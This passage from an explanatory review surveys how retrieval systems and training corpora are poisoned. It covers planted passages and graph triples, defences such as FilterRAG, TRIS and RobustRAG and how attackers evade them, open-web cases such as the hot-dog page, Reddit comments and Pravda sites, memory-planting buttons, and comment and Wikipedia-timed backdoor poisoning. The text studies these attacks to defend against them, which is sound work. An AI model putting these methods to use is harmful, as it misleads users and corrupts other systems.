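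This explanation fits the results, but the experiments don't prove it. Lu and colleagues say their experiments do not establish why a model prefers one claim to another. Varying the number of named authorities between 5 and 25 made little difference, but that range excludes passages with none. The attacks also differed in length. The clearest hint comes from the two versions of CorruptRAG, which make the same claim in different words. The more natural wording did much better, so persuasion seems to depend on the wording as well as on the claim.

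### Attacks on knowledge graphs

Some retrieval systems search a knowledge graph instead of a collection of documents. The graph stores each fact as a triple, such as (Cardiff, located in, Wales), and the system answers by following a chain of triples. One false link can redirect the chain. *RAG Safety* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the American film *Manchester by the Sea*. A single added link between Manchester and England can lead a system to answer that the film was shot in the United Kingdom.

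Zhao and colleagues added up to 20 false triples per question to graphs that averaged about 4,200 triples. They used only entities and relations already in the graph, so the additions would not stand out. On the benchmark WebQSP, the system RoG's F1 score (a combined measure of how correct and complete the answers are) fell from 70.3 to 38.1. Three other systems lost between 10% and 25% of their scores. Random false triples did little damage, which suggests that the harm came from triples that completed a plausible chain.

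At least one planted triple reached the model for more than 90% of the questions. The attackers' answer came first on only 43% of questions for RoG and 14–19% for the other three, so the models rejected much of the false material. In GCR, the most resistant system, a general-purpose model chooses the final answer, which may explain its resistance. Zhao and colleagues also found that models with stronger reasoning over graphs were more sensitive to the planted triples, so better models may not solve the problem, at least for graphs.

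### Filters between the search and the model

Zou and colleagues tested some simple defences against their own attack. Rewording the user's question before the search reduced the attack's success rate from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions. Removing duplicate passages had no effect. Checking for unnatural text helped little, because a language model had written the persuasive part of each planted passage fluently. Later filters look for signs more specific to planted passages, and remove suspicious passages before the model answers instead of tracing the passage responsible afterwards.

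FilterRAG, from Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, relies on the fact that a PoisonedRAG passage crams in words related to the question and the false answer. A small language model first drafts an answer from each retrieved passage by itself. The filter then finds the words in the passage that match the question or the draft in meaning, and computes

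density = occurrences of matching words / number of different words in the passage

FilterRAG removes passages with a density of 0.2 or more, where density is the number of times matching words occur divided by the number of different words in the passage. For example, a planted passage with 25 different words and 8 matches has a density of 0.32, so the filter removes it, while a longer page with 100 different words and 12 matches scores 0.12 and stays. The filter would also remove a short official notice that reads "Passport renewal costs 95", because it would score very high. A variant called ML-FilterRAG reduces such mistakes by giving a trained classifier several other statistics along with the density.

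TRIS, the defence that Munir and colleagues built, applies up to three checks to a list of 50 passages:

- A second encoder computes new embeddings, an algorithm groups the passages by similarity, and the system keeps only the largest group.
- A text comparison removes passages whose opening words overlap heavily with the question.
- A language model answers the question from its weights and compares each passage with that answer. It removes passages that strongly contradict the answer, unless they contain evidence of a genuine update.

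By default, the slow third check runs only when the first two disagree. It keeps any passage it can't judge, and on ten questions about events after the model's training it removed none of the 50 clean passages. The passport fee is a harder case because the model learned the old fee of 80 in training. The check could throw out the correct page without the exception for updates, but that exception may let through an invented update like ToxicRAG's, an attack Munir and colleagues did not test.

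### Answering from each passage separately

Filters have to recognise a planted passage. RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead limits how much influence any one passage can have. The model answers the question from each passage in isolation, and the system then combines the answers. In the simplest version of this idea each passage gets one vote. Suppose k is 5, every clean passage gives the correct fee of 95 and every planted one gives 120:

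| Planted passages | Votes for 95 | Votes for 120 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 95 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 95 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 120 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 120 |

The correct answer wins the vote as long as the clean passages that contain it outnumber the planted ones. One or two planted passages are therefore too few to change the result, but four are easily enough. If some clean passages don't mention the fee, fewer planted passages are needed. For example, if only one clean passage gives the fee, two planted passages outvote it and the answer becomes 120. In the original PoisonedRAG experiments, nearly all of the five retrieved passages were planted, so no way of combining them could have recovered the right answer.

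Isolation should be especially useful against planted passages that claim a correct source is out of date. When the model reads the passport office's page alone, it never sees that claim, so it still answers 95 from that page, and that answer counts in the vote. This remains untested for ToxicRAG, since Lu and colleagues left defences to future work.

RobustRAG combines keywords from the separate answers, keeping only those that enough passages support. It has a mathematical guarantee that a limited number of planted passages can't change the result, whatever they contain. It is weak on questions that require facts from two passages, such as who directed the film that won a certain prize, because a model that reads one passage at a time may be unable to connect them.

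### What the defences cost

The next table gives results for PoisonedRAG's black-box attack with GPT-3.5 as the answering model. Each cell lists percentages for Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, in that order. The FilterRAG figures come from Edemacu and colleagues. The TRIS and RobustRAG figures come from Munir and colleagues, who wrote a simplified version of RobustRAG for the comparison.

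| Defence | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Correct answers, no attack | Correct answers, attacked and defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FilterRAG | 88 / 94 / 82 | 3 / 8 / 9 | 83 / 91 / 86 | 76 / 88 / 82 |
| ML-FilterRAG | 88 / 94 / 82 | 2 / 9 / 6 | 83 / 91 / 86 | 81 / 90 / 85 |
| TRIS (default) | 67 / 87 / 64 | 3 / 14 / 4 | 76 / 74 / 82 | 74 / 58 / 76 |
| RobustRAG | 67 / 87 / 64 | 2 / 1 / 5 | 76 / 74 / 82 | 63 / 5 / 76 |

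The gap between the last two columns shows roughly how much a defence reduces performance on clean questions. The measure is only approximate because the defended systems still had planted passages in their corpora, which may have caused some of the errors. ML-FilterRAG lost at most two points. TRIS lost 16 on HotpotQA, whose questions often require several facts, and RobustRAG lost 69.

That last figure probably makes RobustRAG look worse than it is. In a smaller test with 30 questions per benchmark and a better-chosen threshold, it answered 67% of the HotpotQA questions correctly and let only 3% of attacks through. With the same setting, though, it answered only 37% of the Natural Questions correctly. Munir and colleagues could not reconcile the small test with the large one, so it remains unclear how much accuracy RobustRAG loses. It also needed 31–36 calls to a language model per question,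 versus one for the default version of TRIS.

The FilterRAG tests favoured the defence in another way. Edemacu and colleagues gave the filter two planted and two clean passages per question and passed two to the model, so a perfect filter always had enough clean passages to fill both places. They tested against only one attack, PoisonedRAG, and trained ML-FilterRAG on passages made to imitate it. The results are also sensitive to the filter's threshold. On MS MARCO with GPT-4, lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 cut correct answers from 84% to 62%, while raising it to 0.5 let 54% of attacks succeed.

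An attacker who knows about a filter can word passages to evade it. Munir and colleagues simulated this by rewording the part of each planted passage that resembles the question. The reworded passages ranked almost as well as before, but the text comparison in TRIS no longer caught them. With the third check switched off, attack success rose to 32% on Natural Questions and 44% on HotpotQA. Running that check on every passage cut attack success on Natural Questions to 15% and raised correct answers from 43% to 61%, but added 16–19 seconds per question. TrustRAG, a rival filter, did about as well against such attackers in a 30-question test. Nobody has yet tested TRIS against attackers who know its second encoder or its thresholds.

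Edemacu and colleagues did not report a test with attackers who know about FilterRAG. A long story in the style of ToxicRAG uses many different words, which should lower its density and help it pass the filter, though this needs testing. RobustRAG should hold up better, because its guarantee does not depend on the wording of the planted text. An attacker who knows about RobustRAG has to get more passages into the top k, and Munir and colleagues did not measure how often that works.

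### How far the results carry over

In nearly all these experiments, the attacker knew the target question in advance. Real users word their questions in many ways, but Zou and colleagues' test with reworded questions showed that this protects them less than one might expect. Some attackers also target a whole subject instead of one question. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 135 works published up to April 2026. Of the 64 that mainly present attacks, 31 targeted future questions or stored records that the attacker did not know beforehand, while only 2 of the 56 works on defences dealt with that situation. The survey also counted 42 attacks that place content in the knowledge source before retrieval, but only 4 defences that work mainly at that stage, such as by checking a document's provenance.

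Small corpora make attacks look easier in some studies, such as ToxicRAG, but the original PoisonedRAG results show that millions of clean passages don't prevent an attack, because a passage written for one question can outscore all the others however large the corpus is. The number of retrieved passages matters more than corpus size. TRIS worked well with 10 or more, but with five, 85–93% of attacks succeeded because five passages are too few to form reliable groups. An operator who retrieves five passages can't assume the protection that Munir and colleagues measured with 50.

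The models tested are a larger source of doubt. PaLM 2, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 are several generations old, and the 2026 test of ToxicRAG used only small models. A leading model of 2026 might notice that a changed film cast or a moved capital is implausible, but it could hardly reject a plausible new passport fee without consulting another source.

The experiments also skip most of what a web search engine does, because the researchers put their passages straight into the corpus and ranked them by similarity to the question. A page on the open web has to get into the engine's index and then compete in a ranking that may also consider links and the site's reputation. Real campaigns are better evidence of how often attackers manage this. The laboratory results apply most directly to a company's internal wiki, a support forum or any other closed collection where many people can add text and the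 system ranks by similarity alone.

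## False pages aimed at chatbots on the open web

A false page on the open web can affect a chatbot's answer only if a real search engine retrieves it. In February 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain showed how easily this can happen. He published an article on his personal website, "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", and ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. He filled the other places with imaginary reporters and real ones who had given him permission. The site had few visitors, but within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking as fact, as Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

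Google's Gemini app and its AI Overviews copied the text almost word for word, according to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim, either because it was better at filtering out unreliable pages or slower to pick up this one. At first, some answers from the other tools warned that the article might be a joke. Germain then added a statement that the article was not satire, and he said in On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?* that this seemed to fool the tools. Answers vary with the wording and time of a question, so one reporter's informal test can't prove that the added statement made the difference.

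Reports about pages like this often don't distinguish between three findings: someone published false pages, chatbots cited them, and the chatbots' answers became false. A chatbot can cite a false page in order to reject it, or repeat a claim without linking to any page. The hot-dog test established all three findings, but much of the other evidence establishes only one or two.

### Why one page was enough

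Germain had chosen a subject nobody else had written about. Gizmodo checked how often people searched for it and found a flat line. His article therefore easily met the two conditions for a planted passage. It ranked high because there were hardly any other pages to rank, and the model accepted it because no other page contradicted it.

The speed of the test suggests that the false ranking reached users through live search, since a developer doesn't normally retrain a model and release it within a day. Live search could deliver the ranking as soon as the search engine had indexed the page, with no change to the model's weights. Gizmodo suggested instead that AI companies were feeding new web pages into their models without vetting them. The same pages can still enter training data later.

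Germain's subject was a data void, a term that Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined in 2018. Some voids last only a few hours, as when a disaster makes people search for a small town before reporters have written about what happened. Others persist because nobody has a reason to write about the subject. A manipulator can also create a void by coining a phrase, publishing pages about it and encouraging people to search for it.

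In an experiment from October 2026 that fits this explanation, researchers posted about a made-up concept on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Four tools that search the English-language web cited it within a week, but the researchers' attempts on other topics mostly failed (Southern, 2026, *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*). The made-up concept had no established pages to compete with, which probably helped. The citations alone don't show how many answers presented the concept as real.

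Voids also exist within well-covered subjects. Countless pages discuss Donald Trump, but hardly anyone has had reason to publish one saying that he did not die of rabies. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that members of r/poison, a Reddit group that tries to corrupt AI systems with false posts, once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that he had died of rabies. The group began in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. The follower count shows how many people are interested in the idea, not how often it works.

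Some defences that work in the laboratory fail in a void. Answering from each passage separately protects a system as long as clean passages outnumber planted ones, but in a void the search finds no clean passage on the point. A chatbot could require two independent sources before stating anything as fact, but it would then decline many questions whose true answer appears on only one page, such as when a village museum opens.

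A new false page is less likely to change a chatbot's answer once other pages have filled the void. After the BBC story, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article that gave herself the hot-dog title, but a chatbot kept naming Germain as champion. Germain told Scientific American that this was probably mainly because there were by then more pages about his own claim, including his BBC article and several blog posts. The BBC article had described the title as false, so coverage that debunks a claim may sometimes help keep it in search results. However, this was one attempt with one invented contest, and Germain was guessing at the cause.

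### How the false answers ended

Germain told On Point that the false hot-dog answer lasted for weeks. When Gizmodo checked after the story appeared, Google's AI Overview said that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT gave a hypothetical ranking of famous technology reporters. When asked for real information, it named Germain but said his title came from a single misleading or humorous source. By late May, Google's AI mode described the idea as a hoax and cited him.

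These corrections don't show that the companies had fixed the underlying weakness. Germain had contacted Google before publication, so its staff may have dealt with this one question by hand. His article also gave the search tools their first prominent page explaining that the contest was invented. Either would correct the hot-dog answer without protecting answers on other subjects.

The method seems to have transferred easily to a second invention, a list Germain published of the traffic police who were supposedly best at hula-hooping. During the Scientific American interview, the presenter typed the question into Google and read out an AI Overview about two nonexistent officers: Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, who was said to use hoops to direct traffic, and an officer in Miami who was said to keep three of them spinning.

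The number of people a false page misleads depends on how many ask the question it answers. Google has argued that nobody asks questions like those in this test, which is a fair point about the harm from the test itself. But Germain also found the method being used on questions about health and money, which many people ask.

### Google's spam policy

On 15 May 2026 Google expanded the definition of spam in its rules for websites to include attempts to manipulate the AI-generated responses in Google Search. According to Search Engine Land, the old definition covered techniques for deceiving users or manipulating Google's systems "into ranking content highly". PPC Land reported that the change introduced no new rules, but made clear that existing ones, on matters such as hidden text and mass-produced pages, also apply to AI answers. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong,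 2026) reports that Google, too, described the change as a clarification of rules it already enforced.

That claim makes the policy look like a weaker safeguard. If the rules already applied in February, they did not stop Germain's page. On the day of the update, he found someone else using the same trick. The new wording therefore had no immediate effect on at least one page, but one example from that day isn't enough to tell whether enforcement improved afterwards.

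Google looks for violations with automated systems and, where necessary, human reviewers. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. This penalty can keep a model from retrieving a page, but it doesn't improve how the model assesses the pages it does retrieve. A separate Google guide warns website owners against making a page for every possible variation of a question if the main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI responses.

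The policy leaves several gaps:

- It governs Google Search, so it doesn't bind chatbots that use another search engine or their own index.
- It concerns manipulation rather than truth. An outdated fee on an honest travel blog breaks no spam rule, and a page full of accurate statements can break several.
- Its examples fit websites better than single comments. Google lists forum comments with optimised links as link spam, but a comment can influence a chatbot without containing a link. The general definition would cover such a comment if Google could recognise the intention behind it.

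### Pages that promote products

Commercial pages are less absurd than the hot-dog ranking and harder to classify. Commonly, a company publishes a list of the best products in its field, with itself first and ten competitors below. Germain cited a study in which ChatGPT referred to a company's self-ranking list in about 44% of cases when someone asked for the best product of some kind. That figure covers only citations. Because "the best" is a matter of judgement, many of the resulting answers were not plainly false, but they misled readers into taking an advertisement for an independent comparison.

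In other cases, AI tools made false statements of fact. A brand of cannabis gummies got them to describe its products as "free from side effects", which Gizmodo notes is untrue. Germain told On Point that a supplement company got AI tools to dismiss serious health concerns about its products. He also found a review of a medical product that drew on a fake study the company had put online. Answers about hair-transplant clinics in Turkey and companies selling gold retirement accounts relied on the firms' own press releases. People search for these topics and many pages discuss them, but independent pages may be scarce.

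Reporters found these examples by looking for manipulation, so the examples prove that it happens but not how often it affects answers to ordinary health or financial questions.

Companies can target an assistant's memory as well as its search results. Microsoft's *Manipulating AI Memory for Profit* described this practice in February 2026. A website offers a button for summarising the page with AI, which opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary, but it also plants an instruction, rather than a claim, by telling the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this instruction, it may favour the company in later conversations unrelated to the page. Such a button is evidence of an attempt, which succeeds only if the assistant saves the instruction and uses it later.

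### Short comments on busy pages

A manipulator can add text to a page that search engines already favour instead of building a website and waiting for it to rank. Koebler (2026) reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that peptide sellers have spammed Reddit's biohackers forum to influence ChatGPT and Google. Businesses evidently consider the method worth their effort, but the posts alone don't show how many answers they changed.

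Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), of Cornell Tech, measured that effect under controlled conditions in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. They studied deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a report with citations. To poison these reports, an attacker finds threads and pages that keep turning up in searches on a subject, writes a short recommendation that blends into the discussion, and posts it as a comment, reply or edit. One popular thread can turn up for many related questions, so one comment can influence the answers to all of them.

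The researchers used software to alter pages after an agent had retrieved them and before the model read them. They posted nothing on live sites, because real users might have seen the false content. In one test they added praise for an imaginary restaurant, Sol Azteca, to a discussion of Mexican food in Austin, and the agent recommended the restaurant and cited the discussion. The method worked just as well for an imaginary dating app for divorced men over 50, according to Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* (2026).

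About 13 words were enough to get a fictional product into 38–51% of responses when the agent had retrieved the altered text. Spreading the message over several sources raised the figure to as much as 62%. These rates apply only after retrieval. The chance that a user sees the product is

P(mention) = P(altered page retrieved) × P(mention, given retrieval)

If a thread turned up for a hypothetical 30% of the questions on a subject, the comment would affect about 11–15% of the answers. If a moderator deletes the comment before the search engine indexes it, the chance falls to zero. The experiment did not include moderation. Point.md's *Обмануть ChatGPT можно короткой фразой c Reddit* reports that Reddit, in reply, said it has established systems against spam, bots and coordinated campaigns and makes suspicious accounts confirm their identity.

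The retrieval step is still realistic for the systems in the study. Between 16.7% and 23.4% of the addresses they retrieved came from sites where users write the content, and Reddit supplied the largest share. The researchers ran the full attack on three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. For commercial products, they mainly measured how often the products cited user-written pages. Such pages made up about 12% of citations for Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% for OpenAI's equivalent, according to Begeek's *Une simple phrase sur Reddit peut faire dérailler une recherche avec l'IA*. That thirtyfold difference suggests that OpenAI filters such sources heavily, so a rate measured on an open-source agent can't be applied to every chatbot.

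Filtering out forums can remove useful information, because they often hold the only detailed account of a niche problem. Zhang and colleagues tried blocking community sites, screening sources before use and checking the finished report, but found that no defence worked well without making the answers worse. Detectors of machine-written text also failed, partly because the planted comments were sometimes more fluent than real Reddit comments.

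### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known political case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. The sites have few human readers but publish millions of articles a year. Some researchers concluded that the sites were intended for software, and the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit group that studies disinformation, called the practice "LLM grooming". Researchers disagree about how often chatbots use these pages and why.

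NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells its data to customers including AI developers, published an audit in March 2025. Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues tested the same idea in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, published that August in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. The two studies' results look impossible to reconcile at first.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
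|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 15 false claims from the network, each put in three ways | 13 prompts, on both broad and very specific claims |
| Answers repeating a false claim | 33% | 5% |
| Answers linking to the network | 12% | 8% |

The two audits found nearly the same rate of chatbot links to the network and differed mostly on how often the answers were false. In the Harvard journal's study, most answers that linked to a Pravda site flagged its claim as disputed or unverified, so counting links alone would have overstated the harm.

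The choice of prompts explains part of the difference. NewsGuard took claims that the network had already spread and asked about each one neutrally, then with a question that assumed it was true, and then as someone who wanted help spreading it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chatbots repeat a claim in response to 5% of neutral questions, 20% of leading ones and 65% of requests for propaganda. The average is 30%, although a person who asked neutrally would get a false answer only 5% of the time. Such an audit is a reasonable stress test, but its average does not estimate how often ordinary users get false answers.

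NewsGuard's figures also don't show where many of the false answers came from. A third of the answers repeated a false claim, but only 12% of all answers linked to the network, so at least a fifth repeated a claim without such a link. The chatbot may have read a Pravda page without citing it, found the claim on another site or learned it in training.

Alyukov and colleagues retested examples from NewsGuard's report and added prompts of their own. Some concerned widely discussed claims, such as the one about American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and others concerned obscure details, such as supposed NATO facilities in particular Ukrainian towns. The network's sites turned up mainly on topics about which established news outlets had published little. If the network had changed chatbots' answers in general, its sites should have turned up for both kinds of prompt, so the researchers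 concluded that these data voids explained the links better than successful grooming did.

Their study was small, and a different set of 13 prompts might have given a noticeably different rate. The pattern is more persuasive than the 5% figure because it matches what happened with the hot-dog page and the made-up concept. But a data void and deliberate manipulation can both contribute to the same answer. A network that publishes millions of articles in dozens of languages will cover many subjects that nobody else does, whether or not its owners planned to.

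The explanation affects which remedy to choose. Blocking the network's known addresses would remove its links from answers, at least until the owners registered new addresses or other sites copied the articles, but it would leave the void for another publisher to fill. Alyukov and colleagues instead recommend more reliable coverage of neglected subjects, which would give searches better sources to find. But news organisations can't cover every invented claim in advance, so chatbots also need to recognise when their only source on a subject is poor.

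## How false documents enter training data

A false page that a chatbot finds by searching can also enter the training corpus of a later model, which may then repeat the page's claim without searching. Few companies describe in detail how they turn web pages into a training corpus, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, does. *Olmo 3* (2025), its report on a language model of the same name, lists the steps and how much text they removed. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) outlines similar steps for three other open collections of web text. The Olmo 3 pipeline is therefore a fair guide to how developers build open corpora, though commercial developers may do more.

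### From web page to training corpus

The route into training data begins with a crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves copies. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly publishes snapshots of the web. *Olmo 3* used 104 of these snapshots, which run to the end of 2024 and contain 252.6 billion documents.

Software then extracted the readable text from each page's code and discarded menus and other clutter. Next, simple rules removed addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, documents that were too short or too long, and text with too many symbols, repetitions or common spam phrases. A small classifier identified the language of each document so the team could keep only those in English. Together these filters removed about 85% of the documents, leaving 38.8 billion.

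Many of the documents were copies. Deleting exact duplicates left 12.8 billion, and deleting near-duplicates, such as an article republished under a different header, left 9.8 billion. The software also cut long strings that occurred more than once, which brought the total to 9.7 billion.

Another classifier, trained to tell good examples from ordinary web text, gave each document a quality score. The good examples included chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, so the score roughly measures how much a page reads like a helpful answer. The score also affects how often the page appears in the training data. In one example, the team dropped the lowest-scoring 40% of the text on a topic and repeated the top 5% seven times. Any false claim on a high-scoring page would be repeated too.

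Some developers also have another model rewrite pages as cleaner prose or as questions and answers. For a later stage of training, the *Olmo 3* team had GPT-4o mini turn Reddit posts and comments into multiple-choice questions. If a comment was wrong and GPT-4o mini didn't correct it, the error could be marked as the correct answer.

### What the filters do to false claims

None of these steps is meant to check whether a statement is true, but some remove falsehoods anyway because false text often has other faults.

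| Step | False text it may remove by accident | False text it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling | Pages on sites that block crawlers | Pages on any site that admits them |
| Text extraction | Claims in adverts, menus or images | Claims in the main text and in many comments |
| Rules | Scam pages full of spam phrases | A tidy page about a fake study |
| Language filter | Falsehoods in other languages | Falsehoods in the chosen language |
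| Removal of duplicates | Mass-produced copies of one page | The same claim in different words |
| Quality score | Rambling or incoherent posts | A clear explanation that is wrong |
| Rewriting | Garbled text and odd phrases | Plainly worded claims |

Removing near-duplicates can delete either the outdated version of a page or the correct one. Suppose the archive contains two otherwise identical copies of the passport office's page, from before and after the fee rose from 80 to 95. The *Olmo 3* software keeps the copy with the latest crawl date, so it would discard the old fee. But if a travel site had copied the old page and the crawler visited that site last, the software would discard the correct fee instead.

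A document can also get a high quality score despite containing false claims. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) inserted the claim that gravity does not exist in Australia as a comment on a simulated web page. The page passed the Olmo 3 quality filter with a score almost 300 times the minimum required. The classifier scores the whole document, so one absurd comment on an otherwise ordinary page probably makes little difference to the score.

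Developers can filter training data for misleading content. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a filter for Russian state propaganda, which screens Russian-language text on topics where Russian law suppresses opposing views. This is closer to a truth check than anything in the Olmo 3 pipeline, but it works by topic, so it can also remove accurate pages.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

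Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could get text or images into a training corpus. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an attacker could do this.

One method exploits datasets that contain web addresses instead of content. Collections of captioned images often work this way, so each developer who uses one has to download the images. If a web domain's registration lapses, anyone can buy the domain and put a different image at the old address. Carlini and colleagues calculated that for 60 dollars a year an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million. They bought some expired domains, served no images from them, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

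Researchers tested the effect by training an image model on their own altered copy of the data. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, made the model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of trials. They found no evidence that anyone had used the method for real. The method works less well against text from Common Crawl because the archive stores each page as the crawler found it, so the buyer of an expired domain can influence only future snapshots.

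The other method targets Wikipedia. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the encyclopedia, which at the time came out twice a month. The software that made the snapshots copied articles in a fixed order, so an attacker could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour, and insert a falsehood shortly before. An editor might then correct the live article, but the snapshot would still contain the false version.

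A malicious edit to Wikipedia fails if it is made after the snapshot captures the article, or so early that someone reverts it before then. Carlini and colleagues accounted for both risks and estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. For other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and most of those editions were easier to poison than the English one. The researchers made no edits, and their estimate leaves out the limits and bans that would stop anyone from editing so many articles at once. It is therefore a better guide to the chance of poisoning one chosen article than to how much of the encyclopedia an attacker could poison at once.

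In response to the work on expired domains, the makers of six datasets now publish a SHA-256 hash for each image, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. Carlini and colleagues also added an option to img2dataset, the most popular download tool, to check these hashes. The check rejects images with harmless changes too. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three datasets released after the researchers first published their findings came without hashes.

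For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back so that trusted editors could correct it. A one-day delay would catch about 90% of the edits that editors eventually revert, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues don't report any change to the snapshots.

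### Planted comments across the web

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in the Olmo 3 corpus, so Graf and colleagues looked for a way into the much larger remainder. Many websites let visitors comment below an article, and an attacker can use software to post comments on thousands of them. The attacker does not know which pages a developer will use, so the researchers estimated the chance that a planted comment ends up in the training corpus:

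P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

To estimate the first term, they scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl snapshot and found comments on 3.4%. They then replaced real comments in saved copies of such pages with planted ones, which averaged 37.5 words, and ran the copies through the extraction software. The planted text survived 71.9% of the time. Finally, they applied the Olmo 3 filters. The rules let through 28.8% of the pages, the language filter 40.4% of those, and the quality filter 47.1% of the rest, or 5.5% overall. The chance of inclusion is therefore

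0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

This is about twice Wikipedia's share of the corpus. Removing duplicate documents made no difference because the planted comments were on different pages. The Olmo 3 search for repeated strings would probably miss them too, because it looks for strings of at least 500 bytes and a 37-word comment is usually about half that long.

In separate experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. For 250 comments to survive at a rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to attempt about 190,000 pages. That is not the number of comments the attacker has to post, because the 190,000 include pages with no comments at all. An attacker who skips those pages needs only

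250 / (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300

pages that do have comments. Software can post that many, but not every page with comments accepts them from strangers. In Graf and colleagues' breakdown by platform, at most 23% of such pages let people comment without creating an account. An attacker who used only those would have to search through more than 800,000 pages to find 6,300 of them.

The estimate has other weaknesses. To avoid harming users, the researchers tested posting only on their own copies of WordPress, the most common platform, with default settings that allowed anonymous comments. On real sites, moderators and spam filters would block some comments. The data filters all came from one open pipeline, and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently. The paper's counts are also hard to reconcile. The platform breakdown lists 372,883 pages with comments in 100 archive files, but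 the scan behind the 3.4% covered only 181,857 pages in 200 files. The estimate shows that comments can plausibly reach a training corpus, but the true rate could be several times higher or lower.

GPT-4.1 revised the wording of planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had passed the filters, but their survival rate did not rise significantly. Real comments survived at a similar rate, 7.2%, so the planted text seems to matter less than the page around it.

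Graf and colleagues also tested advertisements, which likewise put an outsider's words on other people's pages. This route failed because Common Crawl saves pages without running the scripts that advertising networks use to load adverts. Of more than a million advertising slots in the saved pages, 93% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advert. When the researchers ran the scripts on 10,000 pages, most adverts loaded in separate frames that the crawler could not read. The little text it found came from the networks themselves or was stray code.

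The researchers had GPT-4o mini rephrase poisoned pages, paragraph by paragraph, in the style of Wikipedia. Claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3% of 300 documents. Strings of random characters survived in about 1%, and the trigger phrase for a backdoor in 6.7%. A developer who rewrites web text this way therefore gets some protection against backdoors, but much less against false claims in ordinary prose.

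Developers could strip out comments before extracting the text, or filter them separately from the rest of the page. Graf and colleagues suggest both, along with giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Developers would also lose useful discussion this way. Website owners could reduce the problem at its source by requiring accounts or limiting how fast one visitor can post.

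### From planted comments to a model's preferences

A comment that enters the corpus does not necessarily influence the model. Graf and colleagues tested this by training models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters (weights). They added short texts that favoured one of two competitors: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they used 40 texts in training and kept 20 others for the test. The test compared the probabilities that the model gave to two answers that differed only in having the names swapped. A score of 50% means no preference.

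The largest model gave these results, averaged over the three pairs:

| Share of training tokens from planted texts | Favoured the planted brand after pretraining | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% (+11.2 points) | 53.6% (+2.3) |
| 0.01% | 71.2% (+18.7) | 54.6% (+3.3) |
| 0.1% | 71.5% (+19.0) | 54.0% (+2.6) |

One planted token in 100,000 was enough to cause a clear shift after pretraining, but instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning, removed most of it. Larger models lost more of the shift. At the highest poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of it and the largest about 14%. The table shows results for planted texts formatted as conversations between a user and an assistant. When the researchers removed the speaker labels, making the texts look more like ordinary comments, the largest model showed no shift after tuning.

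The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even the lowest rate, 0.001%, is about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length used in the inclusion estimate. The experiment therefore does not show that 250 comments could change a model's preference. It also measured preference between brands rather than belief in a false fact, and its models were far smaller than those used in commercial assistants.

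### State media

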